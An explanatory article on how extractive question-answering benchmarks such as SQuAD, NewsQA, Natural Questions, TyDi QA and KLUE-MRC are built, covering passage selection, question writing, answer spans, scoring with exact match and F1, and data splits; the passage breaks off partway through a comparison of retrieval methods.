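# How extractive reading-comprehension benchmarks such as SQuAD and TyDi QA are built

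## What an extractive reading-comprehension benchmark is

An extractive reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of texts, questions and answers that researchers use to measure how well a computer system finds information in writing. The system receives a text and a question and has to return the stretch of the text that answers the question. Researchers call this task extractive question answering because the system extracts its answer from the text instead of writing one. The best-known benchmark of this kind is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Stanford researchers released in 2016. Similar benchmarks exist in Korean, Arabic, Finnish, Telugu and many other languages. The task resembles the last step of a web search, when the engine has found a promising page and must pick out the phrase the user wanted.

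### A passage with its questions and answers

To illustrate the task, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, use a short paragraph about the weather. According to its first sentence, precipitation is any product of condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". Next comes a list of the main forms: drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel (soft pellets of ice) and hail. The paragraph goes on to explain that small droplets grow by colliding with other drops or with ice crystals "within a cloud", and it ends with a definition of showers. Three questions accompany it:

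- "What causes precipitation to fall?" The marked answer is *gravity*.
- Which main form of precipitation is there besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail? The marked answer is *graupel*.
- "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" The marked answer is *within a cloud*.

All three answers appear word for word in the paragraph, but matching words is not always enough to find them. For the question about falling, a reader has to find "falls under gravity" and understand that "under" introduces a cause, not a place. For the graupel question, the reader has to use elimination.

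The passage is the text in which the system must find the answer. It is usually a paragraph, though some benchmarks use whole articles. A span is a continuous stretch of the passage, which the data files record by its start and end positions. Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, give an example from SQuAD in which the question asks which team a man named Rivera played for in Super Bowl XX, and the answer is the span from character 46 to character 59, "Chicago Bears". The position matters because the same words may occur several times in a passage while only one occurrence answers the question. Large language models do not reliably return positions. When Riley, Shakeri and colleagues (2025), in *TyDi QA-WANA*, tested two of Google's Gemini models on questions from West Asia and North Africa, they had the models write out the answer and then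 looked up the first place in the article where those words occur.

Benchmark builders pay annotators to write questions or mark the correct answers. Many annotators are crowdworkers hired through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each span an annotator marks becomes a reference answer, which a scoring program compares with the system's answer. A question may have several reference answers. For SQuAD's development and test questions, at least two crowdworkers besides the question's writer marked an answer.

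Builders also divide the questions into a training set, a development set and a test set. Developers train a system on the first, use the second to compare versions and choose settings, and run the system on the test set only at the end, to get the score they report. SQuAD's builders split the questions by article, with 442 articles for training, 48 for development and 46 for testing, so a system trained on one paragraph of an article about oxygen is never tested on another paragraph from it. For *Natural Questions*, a benchmark of real Google search queries, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues withheld the 7,842 test examples from the public release so that nobody could tune a system to them.

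### Why builders chose spans

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a system that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Span questions have no list of options. A passage of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 spans, so the 17-word first sentence of the precipitation paragraph contains 153, and a 120-word paragraph contains 7,260. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried a program that guessed at random among the grammatical phrases of the passage, and it matched a reference answer on 1.3% of the test questions. Their best program, a statistical model that used about 180 million features of words and grammar, found the right sentence 79.3% of the time but the exact span on only about 40% of questions, so most of the difficulty was in finding where the answer starts and ends.

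A program can score extractive answers by comparing them word by word with the reference answers, because both come from the same text. Freely written answers are much harder to score. Some benchmarks with free answers use BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that systems already outscored people on one of these, the Chinese benchmark DuReader. This probably reflects the weakness of the measure more than the strength of the systems.

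Spans are also easy to collect, since annotators write only the question and highlight the answer. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) point out in their survey of the field, *QA Dataset Explosion*, that the format allows only questions whose answers appear directly in the text. This makes it hard to ask for an interpretation, the author's intentions or an unstated conclusion. Even some plain factual questions do not fit, such as a Google query in Natural Questions about why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R". The annotator marked a Wikipedia paragraph that explains the practice, but no short phrase in it would answer the question. Several benchmarks extend the format by accepting "yes" and "no" as well as spans.

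### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer after this clean-up. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. Precision is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the words in the reference answer that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

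F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". The clean-up removes "the", which leaves four words in the reference answer. Both of the system's words are among them, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and exact match is 0. Both answers come from SQuAD, where two people marked the same place in the text and disagreed only about how much of it to include.

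Precision lowers the score of a system that returns too much text. If a system answered the question about falling precipitation with the whole first sentence of the paragraph, recall would be 1, but only one of the sentence's 16 remaining words would be correct, so F1 would be 0.12. When a question has several reference answers, the program compares the system's answer with each and keeps the highest score. It then averages these scores over all questions and multiplies by 100.

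F1 measures word overlap, not meaning. If the reference answer is "13 July 1318" and the system picks another date in the text, "14 July 1318", precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is again 0.67. Because a wrong date can get the same F1 as a harmlessly trimmed answer, the two scores are best read together.

### Before SQuAD

The first reading-comprehension tests for machines were written for schoolchildren. *Deep Read* (Hirschman, Light and colleagues, 1999) used remedial reading materials for grades 3 to 6, with 120 short stories in the style of news reports and five questions on each, beginning with who, what, when, where and why. Its program picked the sentence that shared the most words with the question and was right 30–40% of the time, against 4–5% for chance. *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013) used crowdworkers to write 500 stories and 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The stories were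 fictional, so that a system could not get the answers from elsewhere, and simple enough for a young child. Both sets were good tests but far too small to train the neural networks of the following years. Larger sets used fill-in-the-blank questions, which a program can generate automatically. The CNN/Daily Mail set, with about 1.4 million questions, deleted a name from each of the summary points that accompany news articles. The Children's Book Test deleted a word from the sentence that follows a 20-sentence excerpt. But in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) reached 73.6% on the CNN questions and 76.6% on the Daily Mail questions with simple systems, close to what they believed to be the ceiling. SQuAD's builders wanted enough human-written questions to train on, and collected more than 100,000.

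### Probing and information-seeking questions

Rogers and colleagues regard the asker's intention as the most fundamental distinction among question-answering datasets. A probing question comes from someone who knows the answer and wants to test whether the reader can find it, as in a school exam. An information-seeking question comes from someone who wants the answer and does not know it. The SQuAD question "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" is a probing question because the crowdworker who wrote it had the answer on the screen. The same question would be information-seeking if it came from someone choosing a university who didn't know the answer.

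Probing questions are useful for testing a particular ability. Benchmark builders can commission thousands of questions that depend on a negation or require combining two sentences, even if people rarely ask such questions in daily life. But writers who have just read the passage tend to reuse its words, so a system can find the answer by matching words. Partly for this reason, *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark in 11 languages, uses information-seeking questions.

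Information-seeking questions are a better guide to how well a search engine or an assistant will serve its users, but they are often vague. In an example from Clark and colleagues, someone who asks what sugar is made from may mean the chemical formula or the plant. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous, which makes them hard to score. They also note that search queries tended to be simple because users did not expect a search engine to handle complicated ones. A high score on SQuAD is therefore evidence that a system reads carefully when the answer is certain to be in the paragraph, but much weaker evidence that it can handle the questions people type.

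Some benchmarks are hard to classify. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed crowdworkers only the headline and summary points of a news article, hoping they would ask questions out of curiosity. Clark and colleagues still group NewsQA with SQuAD. Unlike SQuAD's question writers, NewsQA's had not read the text they were asking about, but they did have to ask about an article that someone else had picked. TyDi QA's annotators could start from a line about apples and ask what disease Steve Jobs died of.

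### Seven benchmarks

The benchmarks below differ in all of these respects and in whether they include unanswerable questions, whose correct label is NULL because the given text does not answer them. KLUE-MRC is the reading-comprehension part of KLUE, a suite of Korean language tests.

| Benchmark | Year | Text | Questions | Who wrote the questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
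| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | English Wikipedia, paragraphs | 107,702 | Crowdworkers who had read the paragraph | None by design |
| NewsQA | 2016 | CNN news articles | 119,633 | Crowdworkers who saw only headline and summary points | Collected (9.5%); see below |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | English Wikipedia, paragraphs | 151,054 | Crowdworkers who had read the paragraph | 53,775 (36%) |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | English Wikipedia, whole pages | 323,045 | Users of Google Search | 51% have no marked answer |
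| TyDi QA | 2020 | Wikipedia in 11 languages, whole articles | 204,337 | Annotators who did not know the answer | Yes; share varies by language |
| KLUE-MRC | 2021 | Korean Wikipedia and news | 29,313 | Crowdworkers who had read the passage | 9,211 (31%) |
| TyDi QA-WANA | 2025 | Wikipedia, whole articles; questions in 10 language varieties | 28,197 | Annotators who did not know the answer | 48–83%, depending on the variety |

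Trischler and colleagues list unanswerable questions among NewsQA's distinguishing features, but Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) report in *Know What You Don't Know*, the paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, that the final NewsQA dataset leaves them out. They also give sizes for SQuAD 1.1's training, development and test sets, which add up to slightly less than the 107,785 questions in the original release.

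The two newest benchmarks, KLUE-MRC and TyDi QA-WANA, are much smaller than the others and put a larger share of their questions into the development and test sets. The share is 40% in KLUE-MRC and 43% in TyDi QA-WANA, compared with between 5% and 19% in benchmarks up to 2020. Large language models may explain part of TyDi QA-WANA's share, since they need little or no training on the benchmark itself. Riley and colleagues gave the Gemini models only written instructions and one worked example of each question type.

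SQuAD's builders describe their work in three stages and NewsQA's in four. With the decisions that they took along the way, the full sequence is longer:

1. Choose the texts and cut them into passages.
2. Get the questions, whether from crowdworkers, from curious annotators or from the logs of a search engine.
3. Decide which types of question to include, and in what proportions.
4. Write the annotation guide, the instructions and examples that tell annotators what to ask and what to mark, and have them mark the answers.
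5. Decide whether to include unanswerable questions, and how to obtain them.
6. For a benchmark in another language, choose between translating existing questions and collecting new ones.
7. Check the labels and set the scoring rules.
8. Test the finished benchmark for shortcuts: regularities in the data that let a system score well without the ability that the builders meant to test.

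## Choosing the passages

Benchmark builders choose passages either before or after they collect questions. SQuAD started with paragraphs and had crowdworkers write questions about them. NewsQA and KLUE-MRC also started with the text. Natural Questions and TyDi QA started with a question and used a search engine to find an article that might answer it. When the text comes first, the builders' filters determine what people can ask about. Starting with questions lets the people asking choose the subjects, but the article may not contain an answer.

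### Starting from the text

To get good articles, Rajpurkar and colleagues used an existing ranking of English Wikipedia by PageRank. An article ranks high when many other articles link to it, and links from high-ranking articles count for more. They drew 536 articles at random from the top 10,000, stripped out images, figures and tables, cut the text into paragraphs and discarded every paragraph shorter than 500 characters (roughly 80 English words). That left 23,215 paragraphs, about 43 per article. Some shorter paragraphs are still in SQuAD because the builders adopted the length rule midway through, as Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) report in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*.

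The ranking excludes articles on minor subjects, and the length rule excludes paragraphs with too few facts for SQuAD's target of five questions each. Removing tables excludes more answers than one might expect. Annotators for Natural Questions could mark a table or list as the location of the answer, and they did so for about a quarter of the questions that had an answer (20% of the marked locations were tables or table rows, and 6% were lists or list items). SQuAD has no questions of this kind, although people who want a sports result or an election date often find it in a table.

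*KorQuAD1.0* (Lim, Kim and Lee, 2019) adapted the procedure to Korean. It used all 143 articles that carry one of Korean Wikipedia's two quality labels and added 1,494 chosen at random, so most of its articles are ordinary ones that no ranking had selected. Lim, Kim and Lee removed images, tables and web addresses, and dropped passages that were shorter than 300 characters or contained mathematical notation. The 300-character minimum is stricter than it would be in English, because Korean writes each syllable as one character and so fits more text into the same length. The rule against mathematics excludes much of physics and engineering, but it also avoids damaged text, such as a SQuAD paragraph about oxygen in which the chemical formula O₂ became the letter O, a line break and the number 2.

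Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *KLUE*, had a legal filter to apply before any other. They wanted text that anyone could copy, alter and redistribute, even commercially, because some existing Korean collections forbid altered versions or are open only to researchers in Korea. Wikipedia met this condition. News articles generally did not, so for KLUE-MRC they signed contracts with two publishers: The Korea Economy Daily, a business newspaper, and Acrofan, whose articles mostly resemble press releases. They turned down Wikitree, a large source of freely licensed news, because its articles often exaggerate. The remaining filters were these:

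- Wikipedia articles that already appear in KorQuAD or another Korean benchmark went out.
- Political news went out, as did every news category with fewer than 100 articles.
- Passages had to be longer than 512 and shorter than 2,048 characters. For Wikipedia, a passage is a section of an article instead of a paragraph.

The result is 23,717 passages, averaging 1,008 characters, from 22,343 documents. Nearly every document supplies a single passage, so the benchmark covers many more subjects than SQuAD, which takes 43 paragraphs from each article. However, it doesn't test systems on political reporting, one of the main subjects of any newspaper.

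NewsQA has the simplest filter. Trischler and colleagues retrieved 90,266 CNN articles with the script written for the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and picked 12,744 at random, including articles on politics, economics and current events. They chose news because they expected reading systems to be most useful for sources that publish a lot and change quickly. Their method of collecting questions also required articles with ready-made summary points. The main restriction is that every text is American broadcast journalism from one outlet, in one house style.

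### Starting from the question

For Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran each query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page was among the top five results. Annotators saw the entire highest-ranked Wikipedia page, including tables and lists. For TyDi QA, Clark and colleagues restricted the Google search to Wikipedia in the language of the question and took the top result. They then removed tables, long lists and fact boxes to focus the test on language.

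The top-five rule in Natural Questions discards questions for which Google ranks other websites higher, probably including many about prices, local services and the latest news. TyDi QA keeps such questions and pairs them with the closest Wikipedia article, which is one reason so many of its questions have no answer. The size of each language's Wikipedia also matters. The average article in TyDi QA has 30,000 bytes in English but only 5,000 in Kiswahili, and Clark and colleagues note that in many languages nobody has written down the information that people ask for.

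Natural Questions and TyDi QA use a search engine to choose articles, where SQuAD used PageRank. Their articles therefore reflect what people ask about, including obscure topics, and leave out important pages that nobody asks about. Kwiatkowski and colleagues defend using only Wikipedia on the grounds that its style is similar to that of other factual sources on the web, though they accept that this may introduce bias. Wikipedia's text also changes daily, so Clark and colleagues took all the articles in each language from one archived snapshot, which lets later researchers use exactly the same text.

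### A paragraph or a whole article

When a search engine supplies the text, the system receives a whole article. An English article in TyDi QA averages about 5,000 words, which gives about 12.5 million possible spans, compared with 7,260 in a 120-word paragraph. The system first has to find the right passage, from an average of 32 per article in Telugu and 74 in Russian, and then pick a span within it. Natural Questions and TyDi QA score these two steps separately. Natural Questions uses the term "long answer" for the paragraph, table or list that contains the answer, and TyDi QA uses "passage answer".

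Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how much each difficulty lowers a system's score. One of their trained systems, a pipeline of two neural networks, had an F1 of 31.4 on short answers when it worked from the full page and also had to decide whether the page contained an answer. Its F1 was 40.4 on just the questions that have an answer, and 57.7 when it was also given the right paragraph. Having to find the paragraph therefore lowered F1 by about 17 points, nearly twice as much as having to decide whether to answer. They write that the easiest form of the task is roughly the same as that of SQuAD 1.1.

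TyDi QA has a similar simplified version, which gives the system only the passage that contains the answer. Multilingual BERT, a Google language model of the time trained on many languages, had an F1 of 50.5 on minimal answers with whole articles and 79.0 on the simplified task. People scored 70.1 and 90.9, respectively. Scores on the two tasks are not strictly comparable, because the simplified version also leaves out unanswerable questions and the Thai and Japanese data, but they show that whole articles are harder for people too.

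Longer texts also make it harder to succeed by matching words. Trischler and colleagues tested this with a program that guesses which sentence contains the answer. It scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight, and picks the highest score. It chose correctly for 79.4% of SQuAD's development questions but only 35.4% of NewsQA's. To see whether length was the cause, they joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs into longer texts. Accuracy fell, but it stayed well above NewsQA's even when the joined texts were at least as long as the news articles, so length explains only part of the difference. Most of the rest is probably because NewsQA's question writers had not read the article.

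Whole articles also take annotators longer. SQuAD recommended that workers spend two minutes marking answers to five questions, or 24 seconds each. Natural Questions annotators took 80 seconds per question on average, although this included judging whether the question was good and marking both a long and a short answer. A builder with a fixed budget can therefore collect more questions on paragraphs, but whole articles are better for measuring how a system would perform behind a search engine.

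### Newspapers, forum posts and product reviews

Most of these benchmarks use passages from Wikipedia, so their scores may not hold for other kinds of writing. Comparing existing benchmarks cannot settle this, because they also differ in their questions, annotators and instructions. Miller and colleagues therefore repeated the construction of SQuAD four times, changing only the source of the passages. They kept the original interface, instructions, worker requirements and pay (adjusted for inflation), and selected passages to match the lengths of SQuAD's.

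The first source was Wikipedia again, with 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000, in their mid-2016 versions. The second was the New York Times of 2015. Its paragraphs are short, so the researchers merged some of them with the paragraph that followed. The third was Reddit posts from January 2016, and the fourth was Amazon customer reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers then ran more than 100 systems from SQuAD's public ranking, exactly as submitted, on the new questions. For comparison, they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 from SQuAD's training set.

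| New test set | Texts | Questions | Average loss of F1, systems | Average loss of F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Developers had compared their systems on the same SQuAD test set for almost four years, which can produce systems that fit that set's questions and little else. Miller and colleagues found no sign of this, as scores fell only slightly on new Wikipedia articles. Most systems also did only slightly worse on newspaper text, which supports the view that Wikipedia resembles other factual writing.

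Systems did much worse on forum posts and reviews. XLNet, the top system in the study, matched the researchers' F1 of 95.1 on the original SQuAD questions, but on Amazon reviews it scored 81.7 and the researchers scored 92.1. Human scores fell about as much on Reddit and Amazon as on new Wikipedia articles, so the forum posts and reviews were not simply harder to understand.

To explain the drop in scores, Miller and colleagues compared the questions by type of answer, difference in grammar between the question and the answer sentence, and kind of reasoning required, which they judged by hand for 192 questions from each set. About 20% of the Reddit questions and 19% of the Amazon questions needed general knowledge to connect the words of the question with those of the text, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But when they calculated what the systems would have scored if only these proportions had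 changed, the differences explained very little of the drop. Training on more data did not reliably help. One system trained on six question-answering datasets beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon, but many others with the same training gained little or nothing.

The systems ranked in almost the same order on Amazon reviews as on SQuAD, and each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on the reviews. The strongest systems therefore lost the least. One version of XLNet lost 9.2 points on Amazon, while an older system lost 21.0. All the systems date from 2020 or earlier, and this trend suggests that later ones would lose less. The more lasting finding is that a test set drawn from a single kind of text can rank systems correctly and still greatly overstate how well they will do on other kinds.

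### Harder passages and harder questions

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) found that choosing difficult passages did not make the questions more difficult, although they had expected it to. Their questions were multiple-choice with four options, so the result applies only tentatively to extractive benchmarks.

They took passages from seven sources:

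- children's stories from MCTest
- fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of older books
- articles from the magazine Slate
- English exams for middle and high schools
- exams for admission to graduate and law schools
- Wikipedia articles on science
- Wikipedia articles on the arts and society

Crowdworkers wrote 4,340 questions, 620 for each source and one per passage. For half of the questions, a language model tried to answer each one as soon as the worker had written it, and the worker earned a bonus if the model failed. Sugawara and colleagues defined the difficulty of a question as the accuracy of people minus the average accuracy of eight other models. Their main results cover the questions with the clearest answers, where people were right 93.1% of the time and the models 78.2%, a gap of 14.9 points.

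The children's stories produced the largest gap, 21.1 points, and Slate produced the smallest, 11.0. The gap was 18.8 for the school exams and 14.8 for the graduate admission exams. The researchers call this variation small, though the largest gap is nearly twice the smallest. The results go against their expectation that harder texts would produce harder questions.

Passage length made no difference to difficulty (a correlation of 0.01). Nor did the rarity of the words (0.02). For readability they used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

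grade = 0.39 × average words per sentence + 11.8 × average syllables per word − 15.59

Passage complexity had a correlation of −0.08 with question difficulty, so more complex passages had, if anything, slightly easier questions by this measure. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that people make more mistakes on complex passages, which narrows their lead over the models.

This is compatible with the results on Reddit and Amazon. Miller and colleagues measured how much a system's performance drops on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, while Sugawara and colleagues asked whether some texts lead people to write harder questions. None of the seven sources was as informal as a forum post, and all of the passages were excerpts, so the finding on length does not apply to whole articles. The multiple-choice format may also matter, because the writer invents the wrong options and can make them tempting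 for any passage. In an extractive benchmark, the wrong answers come from the passage, so a paragraph with ten dates contains more possible wrong answers than a paragraph with one.

### Selecting text for a particular skill

The source of a passage hardly affected difficulty in the expected way, but it did affect what people asked about. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 980 questions by the kind of understanding they required. Technical arguments, like those in the graduate admission exams, led to questions about logic. Stories led to questions about places and the order of events. Opinionated or argumentative writing led to questions about the author's attitude or the overall point. Wikipedia articles seldom led to such questions, so a benchmark built only on Wikipedia will contain few of them, and the span format also rules most of them out.

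Some builders use this effect deliberately. DROP, a 2019 benchmark for questions that involve arithmetic, sorting or counting, draws on Wikipedia passages that contain numbers, since many other paragraphs would give a worker nothing to add up or compare. Similarly, a builder could test whether systems can identify whom "she" or "they" refers to by selecting passages with several people and many pronouns.

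The filter makes the desired questions possible, but it doesn't guarantee them. A worker with a paragraph full of numbers can still ask who won the match. Sugawara and colleagues likewise describe their own results as tendencies, not rules. To be sure the questions test the intended skill, builders also have to check them. MultiRC, a benchmark that requires combining several sentences, uses passages from news, science textbooks and stories, and excludes every question that a reader could answer from a single sentence.

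Selecting number-heavy passages helps measure how well a system handles numbers, but the average score is then a weak indicator of performance on ordinary text, where such passages are less common.

### Dividing the texts between training and testing

After collecting the texts, the builders divide them into training and test sets. KorQuAD and NewsQA split by article, as SQuAD does. No document appears in more than one of KLUE-MRC's three sets, since their document counts add up to the total.

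Dividing the data by article can leave the test set with few subjects. SQuAD's 9,533 test questions come from only 46 articles, so each article accounts for about 2% of the score on average, and being unusually good or bad at one subject can noticeably change a system's score. By contrast, KLUE-MRC's 5,918 test questions come from 5,094 documents. Builders can avoid the problem by taking fewer passages from each article, but they then have to find and prepare more articles.

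Kwiatkowski and colleagues split Natural Questions at random by question. No two questions are worded identically, but popular pages attract many questions, and 79% of the pages in the development set also occur in the training set. A system could therefore learn from the training set where the answers on a page tend to be. To find out how much this helps, they tried two programs that copy answers from the training set without using the page's text. One returns the paragraph or table that annotators marked most often for that page. The other finds the training question worded most like the new one and returns the answer marked for it. A third program, which needs no training data, always returns the first paragraph, because Wikipedia articles usually open with a summary. The table gives the scores for long answers on the development set.

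| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paragraph of the page | 22.2 | 37.8 | 27.8 |
| Most often marked answer for the page | 43.1 | 20.0 | 27.3 |
| Answer to the most similar training question | 37.7 | 28.5 | 32.4 |
| Best trained system in the paper | 52.7 | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| One person (on a smaller sample) | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |

Copying the answer to the most similar question yields more than half of the trained system's F1, so some of that system's score may come from familiarity with the pages rather than from reading. The first-paragraph program has low precision because it returns a paragraph even when the page contains no answer. Its recall is more informative, since it shows that the first paragraph contains the answer to 38% of the questions that have one.

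The same program, which always chooses the first passage, does better still on some of TyDi QA's languages. Clark and colleagues report an average F1 of 30.2 for it, with scores ranging from 19.4 in Japanese to 64.7 in Arabic, where the first passage was correct for 71% of the answerable questions. Multilingual BERT scored 81.7 in Arabic, only 17 points higher than a program that reads nothing. In Korean, BERT scored only 56.8 but was 37 points ahead of the first-passage program, which scored 19.9.

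Overlap between training and test pages can be realistic, since people keep asking about the same popular subjects and a search engine may have seen a page before. But a single score then mixes reading with memory. Builders can separate the two by assigning each page to only one set, or by reporting separate scores for pages that occur in training and pages that do not. SQuAD's format removes the first-paragraph shortcut because the system receives a single paragraph that the builders have already chosen.

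## Getting the questions written

Benchmarks differ most in how much of the text the question writer has seen. SQuAD's writers read the whole paragraph. NewsQA's saw a headline and a few summary points, and TyDi QA's saw the first 100 characters of an article. The people whose Google searches became Natural Questions had no text in front of them. Writers who have read the answer produce questions quickly and cheaply, and the questions usually have one clear answer, but they tend to reuse the text's wording.

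### Writers who read the paragraph

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired SQuAD's question writers through Daemo, a crowdsourcing platform built on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers had to live in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, with an approval rate of 97%. For each paragraph of an article, they typed up to five questions and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. The instructions suggested spending about four minutes per paragraph. Workers who could not think of five questions could write three or four, though the instructions described this as worse. Workers also saw a sample paragraph with good and bad questions and the reasons they were good or bad.

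To discourage workers from turning the paragraph's sentences into questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked them to use their own words, repeated the request above every paragraph and disabled copying and pasting. This worked only in part, because workers could still retype a sentence. One SQuAD question reads "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", and its paragraph contains "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." Trischler and colleagues labelled 1,000 SQuAD questions by hand and found that in 39.8% of them the important words also appeared right next to the answer.

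Based on the published figures, SQuAD's questions cost roughly $14,000 to write, or 13 cents each. Workers wrote 107,785 questions on 23,215 paragraphs, or 4.6 per paragraph, so they usually came close to the target of five. At four minutes per paragraph, this took about 1,550 hours, paid at $9 an hour. Collecting two more answers to each of the roughly 20,100 development and test questions, at the recommended 24 seconds per answer, added about 270 hours and $2,400. These estimates assume that workers kept to the recommended pace, and they leave out platform fees and the researchers' own time.

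### Writers who see a headline or an opening line

For NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues wanted questions that a system could not answer by matching words, including some that the article would not answer. They therefore had separate groups of crowdworkers write and answer the questions. The question writers saw only an article's headline and the summary points that CNN publishes with it, and each could write up to three questions. In the sample task, the summary points are about women who jointly received the 2011 Nobel Peace Prize, and the example questions are about who the winners were and what country they came from. Trischler and colleagues rejected questions that shared many words with the summary points, because workers could otherwise treat the points as a short article and write SQuAD-style questions about them. The finished set averages 9.4 questions per article, so a typical article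 had at least four writers.

For TyDi QA, Clark and colleagues showed annotators the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article, about 15 to 20 words of English. Annotators had to write questions that they wanted answered and that the prompt did not answer. Clark and colleagues compare the prompt to a scene in a film or a dog on the street, something a person notices and then wonders about. Annotators could ask about anything the prompt brought to mind, whereas QuAC, an earlier benchmark of conversations about a text, also hid the text from its question writers but had them ask about one particular subject. Clark and colleagues discouraged only requests for opinions, such as "What is the best kind of gum?", and conversational questions, such as "Who is your favorite football player?" They accepted small typing errors because real users make them.

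Clark and colleagues checked 100 questions against their prompts to see whether writers had followed the instructions. No prompt answered its question. Every question shared one or two words with its prompt, typically a name, and none strayed as far as a question about Steve Jobs written after reading about apples. Writers therefore seem to have made little use of their freedom to stray from the prompt.

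Riley and colleagues kept this procedure for TyDi QA-WANA but lengthened the prompt to 150 characters. They also discarded any question for which a Google search of the relevant Wikipedia found no article. They reviewed a few of each writer's questions, first in English and then in the writer's own language, before letting the writer start.

The procedure ensures that the annotator wrote the question without the answering passage on the screen, which keeps the passage's wording out of the question. Nobody can verify that a paid annotator really wanted to know the answer.

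### Questions from search logs

Natural Questions had no question writers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several people had entered into Google within a short period. They chose long queries because these are more complex and therefore harder for a system. Most search queries are not questions, so they kept only those that matched at least one of five patterns:

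1. The query starts with "who", "when" or "where", followed directly by a form of "do" or a modal verb such as "can", as in "where does the nature conservancy get its funding". A form of "be" or "have" also counts if another verb comes later, as in "who is the song killing me softly written about".
2. It starts with "who", followed directly by any verb other than "be": "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s".
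3. It names several people, places or things and also contains an adjective, an adverb, a verb or a determiner (a word such as "the" or "which"). The query "how far is chardon ohio from cleveland ohio" fits this description.
4. It contains a phrase that names a category, next to a preposition or a relative clause. In "american comedian on have i got news for you", the category is "american comedian" and the preposition is "on".
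5. It ends with a phrase that names a category and contains no preposition or relative clause. An invented example is "what is the world's most expensive single malt whisky".

Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the Chardon query as an example of the fourth pattern and the comedian query as an example of the fifth. But the comedian query contains two prepositions, which the fifth pattern rules out, so their numbering is probably off by one.

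A manual check showed that most questions of eight words or more passed the patterns used to filter queries for Natural Questions, except those beginning with "how to". The dataset therefore leaves out most requests for instructions and every question shorter than eight words. The length limit excludes many questions, since the English questions in TyDi QA average only 7.1 words. Annotators then rejected queries that were ambiguous or incomprehensible, asked for an opinion or rested on a clearly false assumption. They did this before seeing the Wikipedia page, so that its contents could not influence them.

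Only companies that run search engines, or researchers with access to their logs, can collect questions this way. Among other benchmarks of this kind, WikiQA (3,047 questions) and MS MARCO (100,000) use queries from Microsoft's Bing, and DuReader uses queries from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

### How seeing the answer changes the questions

Clark and colleagues measured lexical overlap to see how much question writers reuse the words they have just read. They counted the words each question shares with the 200 characters of text around its answer, excluding the language's 100 most frequent words. They compared TyDi QA with two multilingual benchmarks whose question writers had seen the answers. MLQA's questions were first written in English in the style of SQuAD, and XQuAD consists of 1,190 SQuAD questions and their translations into ten languages.

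| Benchmark | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic | Questions in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| MLQA | 0.91 | 0.61 | not included |
| TyDi QA | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The English figures are the cleanest comparison because they involve no translation. XQuAD's translators saw the question and the passage together, which may have led them to use the same words in both. In English, an XQuAD question shares on average four times as many words with the text around its answer as a TyDi QA question does. The TyDi QA average is 0.38 words, so at least 62% of its English questions share no words with that text, apart from very common ones. Question length may explain part of the difference, since a short question has fewer words to share.

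Hiding the article had a similar effect on NewsQA. Trischler and colleagues labelled 1,000 of its questions in the same way as SQuAD's, and word matching was enough for 32.7%, compared with 39.8% in SQuAD. Questions that require inference or combining several sentences made up 33.9% of NewsQA and 20.5% of SQuAD. The gap between the datasets was larger when they tested finding the answer sentence by shared words, partly because of the length of the news articles.

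Overlap can also lead developers to choose the wrong search method. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) tested systems that were given only a question and had to find the answer in English Wikipedia, split into 13 million blocks of text. The paper compared two ways of finding the right block. BM25, a standard formula, ranks blocks by the words they share with the question, giving rarer words more weight. The other method, a neural network, turns the question and each block into lists of 128 numbers and looks for the best match between the lists.

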